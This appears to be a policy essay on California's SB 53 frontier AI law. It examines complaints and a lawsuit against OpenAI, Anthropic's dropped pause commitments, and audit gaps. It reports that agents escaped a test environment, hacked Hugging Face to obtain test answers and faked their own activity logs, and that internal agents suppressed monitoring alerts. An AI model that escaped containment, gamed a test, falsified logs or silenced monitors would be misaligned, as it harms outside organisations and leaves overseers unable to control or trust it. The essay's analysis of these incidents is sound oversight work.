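The first public accusation under SB 53 came about five weeks after the law took effect. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI violated the law when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software, in February 2026 without safeguards that its own framework required. Nolan (2026) reported in Fortune that fines could run to millions of dollars and that the case might set a precedent.

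OpenAI had rated the model "high" for cybersecurity risk, the first time it had given a model that rating. The Midas Project read OpenAI's framework as requiring protections to keep a model with that rating from acting against its developer's wishes. OpenAI called the wording ambiguous and said it had meant to require those protections only for models that could also work on their own for long periods, which it did not think GPT-5.3-Codex could do. An OpenAI spokesperson told Nolan that the company was sure it had complied with SB 53 and similar laws.

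The speed of the complaint counts in the law's favor. A small group with no inside access compared two public documents, the framework and the new model's safety report, and found a possible conflict within days. Disclosure is supposed to work best for specialist readers like these. Job seekers could do nothing similar with New York's bias audits.

But OpenAI both wrote the disputed sentence and interpreted it. Courts often interpret an ambiguous contract against the party that drafted it, which encourages clear drafting. SB 53 contains no such rule, and its protection for reasonable, good-faith statements may help a developer that has overstated its compliance. The dispute gives developers reason to make their next frameworks clearer, but they could do that by removing the disputed requirement.

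The Midas Project made a second complaint in September 2026, again accusing OpenAI of breaking its framework. Both complaints are allegations, not findings. The group can't sue OpenAI under SB 53, so the attorney general would have to bring the case. A finding against OpenAI would establish only that it had broken a promise. A finding either way would leave open whether GPT-5.3-Codex was dangerous.

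### Agents that got out of test environments

In July 2026, hundreds of AI agents escaped an isolated test environment at OpenAI, reached the internet and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. (An agent is an AI system that carries out tasks on its own.) According to Mission Local, the agents were trying to get the answers to a cybersecurity test that OpenAI had given them.

OpenAI announced the incident on July 21. It says it learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it, days after the event. SB 53's 15-day reporting deadline would not have helped during those days, because the period starts when the developer discovers an incident. The law requires developers to describe how they would identify incidents, but does not require those methods to be effective.

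The state did not treat the attack as reportable. At a legislative hearing on August 10, Jonathan Snow of the Office of Emergency Services testified that the attack "did not meet the threshold" under SB 53. The office later told Mission Local that the law does not make every cybersecurity incident at an AI company reportable. This position is understandable given the four kinds of incident that SB 53 covers.

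| What a developer must report | How the Hugging Face attack compares |
|---|---|
| Someone gains access to a model's underlying files, or changes or steals them, and death or injury results | The agents attacked another company, and nobody has reported an injury |
| A catastrophic risk comes true and causes harm | Nobody has reported harm |
| The developer loses control of a model, and death or injury results | OpenAI lost control, but nobody has reported an injury |
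| A model deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk | Arguable |

The incident in the last row is the hardest to classify. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, found that the agents had faked parts of their own activity logs. OpenAI had designed the test to measure hacking ability, not to provoke deception, so the exception for tests might not apply. But the developer would still be the first to judge whether the deception showed a materially higher risk of a catastrophe, and it has an obvious interest in the answer.

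The first three rows leave out near misses, which are often the most useful incidents to learn from because nobody has been hurt yet. An aviation regulator that heard only about crashes would learn much less about preventing them. California's legislators could have included near misses in all of the categories, but they limited some to actual harm.

Most of what the public knows therefore comes from voluntary disclosure. OpenAI published a technical report and gave METR and another research group, Redwood Research, access to write an independent one. Anthropic and Meta later disclosed that their systems had also gained unauthorized access to outside organizations. These disclosures are some evidence that transparency doesn't always need a mandate, since companies that fear bad publicity might have kept quiet.

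Voluntary disclosure had limits. OpenAI restricted the outside researchers to an 18-day period that began more than a month after it had detected irregular activity in May. At OpenAI's request, they also agreed not to examine how effective its safeguards had been or how well it had investigated and fixed the problem. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the policy group Encode AI, told Mission Local that the researchers did a good job but that their report barely touched on OpenAI's failures as an organization. In September, Reuters linked OpenAI to an earlier incident, in May, that the company had not disclosed.

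Wiener, the state senator who wrote both bills, believes SB 1047 would have covered the July attack, and he is probably right about its reporting requirement. The bill's definition of an incident included a model acting autonomously without a user's request and a critical failure of a developer's controls, even if nobody was hurt. But the incident had to demonstrably increase the risk of a critical harm, so OpenAI could still have disputed whether the attack qualified.

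It is much less certain whether SB 1047 would have prevented the attack. Calvin argues that it would have led to mandatory audits and required companies to take more measures against losing control. An auditor might have noticed the weakness in the test environment, or might have checked a list of documents and missed it, as New York City's staff did with bias audits. But OpenAI's leaders no longer defend SB 53 as adequate, and since the attack they have publicly called for a stronger version.

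Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the committee that held the hearing, said it was unclear whether anyone was complying with SB 53. She added that when the legislature passed the law, no frontier company had met its thresholds for an incident report. The public can't easily check compliance because incident reports are confidential. From 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must publish an annual summary that does not identify the companies. If a summary contains no incidents, readers will not be able to tell whether developers were careful, failed to report incidents, or had only incidents that the law's definitions exclude.

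### The attorney general's lawsuit

In August, Attorney General Rob Bonta announced a formal investigation of the Hugging Face attack, and in late September he served OpenAI with a subpoena for information. According to the California Attorney General's notice of the subpoena, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026), his department was also monitoring the AI industry's compliance with California laws.

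California Attorney General Bonta sued OpenAI on November 16. The first page of his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* lists two legal grounds, the state's unfair competition law and its public nuisance law, but not SB 53. A violation of SB 53 could still form part of a claim under the unfair competition law, which lets the state sue over business practices that other laws forbid. But according to Smalley (2026), in *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*, the state seeks penalties of $2,500 per violation, which is the rate in the unfair competition law, while the maximum under SB 53 is $1 million.

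Bonta alleges that OpenAI misled the public by promising strict controls on its experiments while failing to follow its own internal policies. He also alleges that OpenAI tested models it knew were dangerous, without proper oversight, in an environment with known weaknesses, and that the attack was therefore foreseeable. According to the complaint, OpenAI ignored or missed signs in the weeks before the attack that agents had escaped. No court has yet ruled on these allegations.

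OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, replied that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI lab has identified. He pointed to the technical and independent reports and to stronger safeguards, according to *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026). The company also said that it had notified the affected organizations and would continue to work with Bonta's office. Similar incidents at other developers might make OpenAI's carelessness look less unusual, but they are a weak defense against a claim that the testing was dangerous.

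The possible legal grounds differ in how much a developer can do to avoid them by watching its words.

| Legal ground | What the state would have to prove | Could a developer avoid it by promising less? |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | OpenAI broke its framework, failed to make a required report or made a materially false statement | Mostly |
| Unfair competition, for deception | OpenAI's statements about its safeguards were likely to mislead people | Mostly |
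| Public nuisance | OpenAI's testing interfered substantially and unreasonably with the safety of the public | No |

Public nuisance is the closest of these to a duty of care, because a court has to decide whether the conduct was reasonable given the harm it threatened. Governments first used this old doctrine against things like blocked roads and foul smells, and courts disagree about how far it extends. Local governments in California used it against companies that had sold lead paint, and the companies settled for $305 million in 2019. In 2021, Oklahoma's highest court refused to apply it to a maker of opioid painkillers. OpenAI will probably argue that an attack on one company is not an injury to the public.

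Disclosure helped the state's deception claim. Bonta could compare OpenAI's conduct with its statements about monitoring and secure testing, and he also relies on reports the company published in October and November. In one, OpenAI disclosed that agents it used internally had been able to suppress monitoring alerts. But the comparison is useful only because another law forbids misleading the public.

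The case could also make developers less candid. A company that sees a rival's research reports quoted in a lawsuit may publish less of its own research, much as New York employers declined to post audits that could help a plaintiff. SB 53 limits this effect by requiring developers to publish some information, but it doesn't require the detailed research that Bonta found useful.

According to the complaint, OpenAI told Bonta's office in response to the subpoena that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. SB 53's public reports had not included that figure. Bonta alleges that OpenAI otherwise answered with public information, blog posts and redacted messages, and that it refused to describe all the incidents it knew about. If so, even an official with the power to demand documents struggled to learn what had happened. But a court can enforce a subpoena, and journalists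 and researchers have no comparable power.

The size of the fines may depend on how the court counts violations. To illustrate, at $2,500 per violation, counting each of 80 losses of control would produce a total of $200,000, a negligible amount for OpenAI. If the court instead counted every Californian who read a misleading statement, and a million had, the total would be $2.5 billion. The order Bonta wants could matter more than the fines. He is asking a judge to make OpenAI change its practices and give up profits from them, whereas SB 53's own penalty section provides only for fines.

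Other states have pursued OpenAI without a law like SB 53. Alabama's attorney general opened an investigation in August under the state's Deceptive Trade Practices Act and other consumer protection laws, according to the office's *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026). The Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* reports that a coalition of attorneys general demanded information from OpenAI. The coalition also went further than anything in SB 53 by asking OpenAI to stop the tests that had led to the attack until it could show that it could run them safely.

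Private groups have also sued under general law. Four days before Bonta sued, four advocacy groups filed the Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX. They cite reports that several of these companies were investigating thousands of incidents in which AI models had acted without human control. The groups seek court orders under the same unfair competition law, which addresses part of OpenAI's complaint about being singled out.

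### A framework its author can rewrite

Developers can change their safety commitments as well as break them. Anthropic's first safety policy, published in 2023, committed the company to pause training more powerful models if its safety measures fell behind. In February 2026, the company dropped its commitments to pause unilaterally. It argued that if one careful developer stopped while others continued, the least careful developers would set the pace of development, and the world might end up less safe.

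SB 53 did little to prevent this. A large developer may change its framework at any time, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days, and the justification does not have to be persuasive. Anthropic had also published a separate document in December 2025 to comply with SB 53, and described its older policy as voluntary. A developer can therefore keep its most ambitious promises outside the document the law requires it to follow.

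The law binds a developer to whatever version is in force. Suppose a developer promises in its framework to get outside testing before every release. If it releases an untested model on March 1 and deletes the promise on March 10, it has still broken the law. If it deletes the promise on February 27, it can release the model on March 1 and arguably has until late March to publish the change. People who relied on the old framework would learn about the new one only after the release. Requiring developers to publish changes 30 days in advance would close this gap, though it would not stop them from making the changes.

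The main restraint on rewriting commitments is publicity. On November 18, 2026, the Center for AI Safety released a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company," and its organizers cited the change to the pause commitments, according to The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO*. The center counted more than 1,000 signatures within a week. Anthropic has not restored the commitments, so the criticism has somewhat hurt its reputation without changing the policy. Other developers may even conclude that it is safer to make no promises, since companies that had not promised to pause did not face the same criticism.

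A duty of care would not let a developer lower its own standard in this way. The duty could still weaken if every developer dropped the same precaution and courts accepted that as industry practice. A legislature could guard against that by writing certain precautions into the law, such as a secure environment for testing models that can hack.

### How much one year of cases can show

One clear case is enough to prove that a gap exists, even without a comparison group. The Hugging Face attack shows that a developer can lose control of hundreds of agents, and that those agents can attack another company, without the state considering the event reportable.

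The same attack is poor evidence of whether SB 53 makes developers more careful. Suppose, for illustration, that frontier developers would have ten serious incidents a year with no law and five with an effective one. If the incidents were independent of each other, the chance of at least one in a year would be above 99 percent either way. At least one incident, such as the July attack, was therefore almost equally likely whether the law had halved the number of incidents or done nothing. To measure the law's effect, researchers would have to count incidents over several years, using a consistent definition, and compare them with reports from before the law, which do not exist.

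The known cases are also a biased sample, because they involve companies that disclosed something or that victims or reporters caught. OpenAI appears in most of them, which could mean that it is less careful than its competitors, that it tests riskier models, or that people watch it more closely. If SB 53 led another developer to cancel a dangerous test, the cancellation would not have made the news.

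The safeguards OpenAI added after July are harder to credit to any one cause. Publicity probably contributed, which would fit the studies of companies that improved after exposure. But OpenAI also faced investigations by several states, questions from Congress and possible damages, and it had its own reasons to keep its agents from attacking other companies or its internal systems. None of these pressures came from SB 53's reporting rules.

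### Who checks the developers

The incidents increased interest in independent checks on what developers say. Under California's new law on chatbots and children, auditors will check whether companies have met a risk-management duty. Newsom's September order to state agencies could also lead to independent verification of frontier developers. But under the current frontier AI law, an auditor could establish only whether a developer had followed its own framework, so developers with vaguer frameworks might get better audit results.

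The federal government has relied on voluntary commitments. Six companies, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, have agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31, 2026, Reuters reported on December 3 in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. The agreement puts into practice commitments that companies signed with President Trump in September. The companies will choose and pay the auditors, who will start without knowing what they are supposed to check, because the deadline for minimum standards for the companies' internal controls is a month later, on January 31, 2027.

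The METR and Redwood Research review shows a problem with that arrangement. The researchers were competent and the report was public, but the company under review had decided which weeks and which questions they could examine. An audit law could give those decisions to a regulator and require the auditor to send serious findings directly to the regulator. Without these provisions, a company that dislikes an auditor's questions can hire another auditor next year.

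Since August 2026, the European Commission has had the power to evaluate general-purpose models itself, without relying on an auditor the company picks, and to restrict their sale and fine their developers. By mid-October it had reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic how they contain and test their models, according to The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports*. On December 4, Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies as soon as that month.

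Those investigations could become the first real test of a duty of care for frontier models, because the AI Act's risk-management duties apply regardless of what a developer promises in its framework. But the act's exemption for research, testing and development before a model goes on the market may block the Commission. Some lawyers argue that the exemption covers these incidents because the agents escaped during tests. The Commission could answer that an attack on an outside company's servers is no longer just a test. If the lawyers are right, Europe's duty has much the same gap as California's reporting rules, and a developer's most dangerous models would be subject to the fewest obligations in the months before their release.
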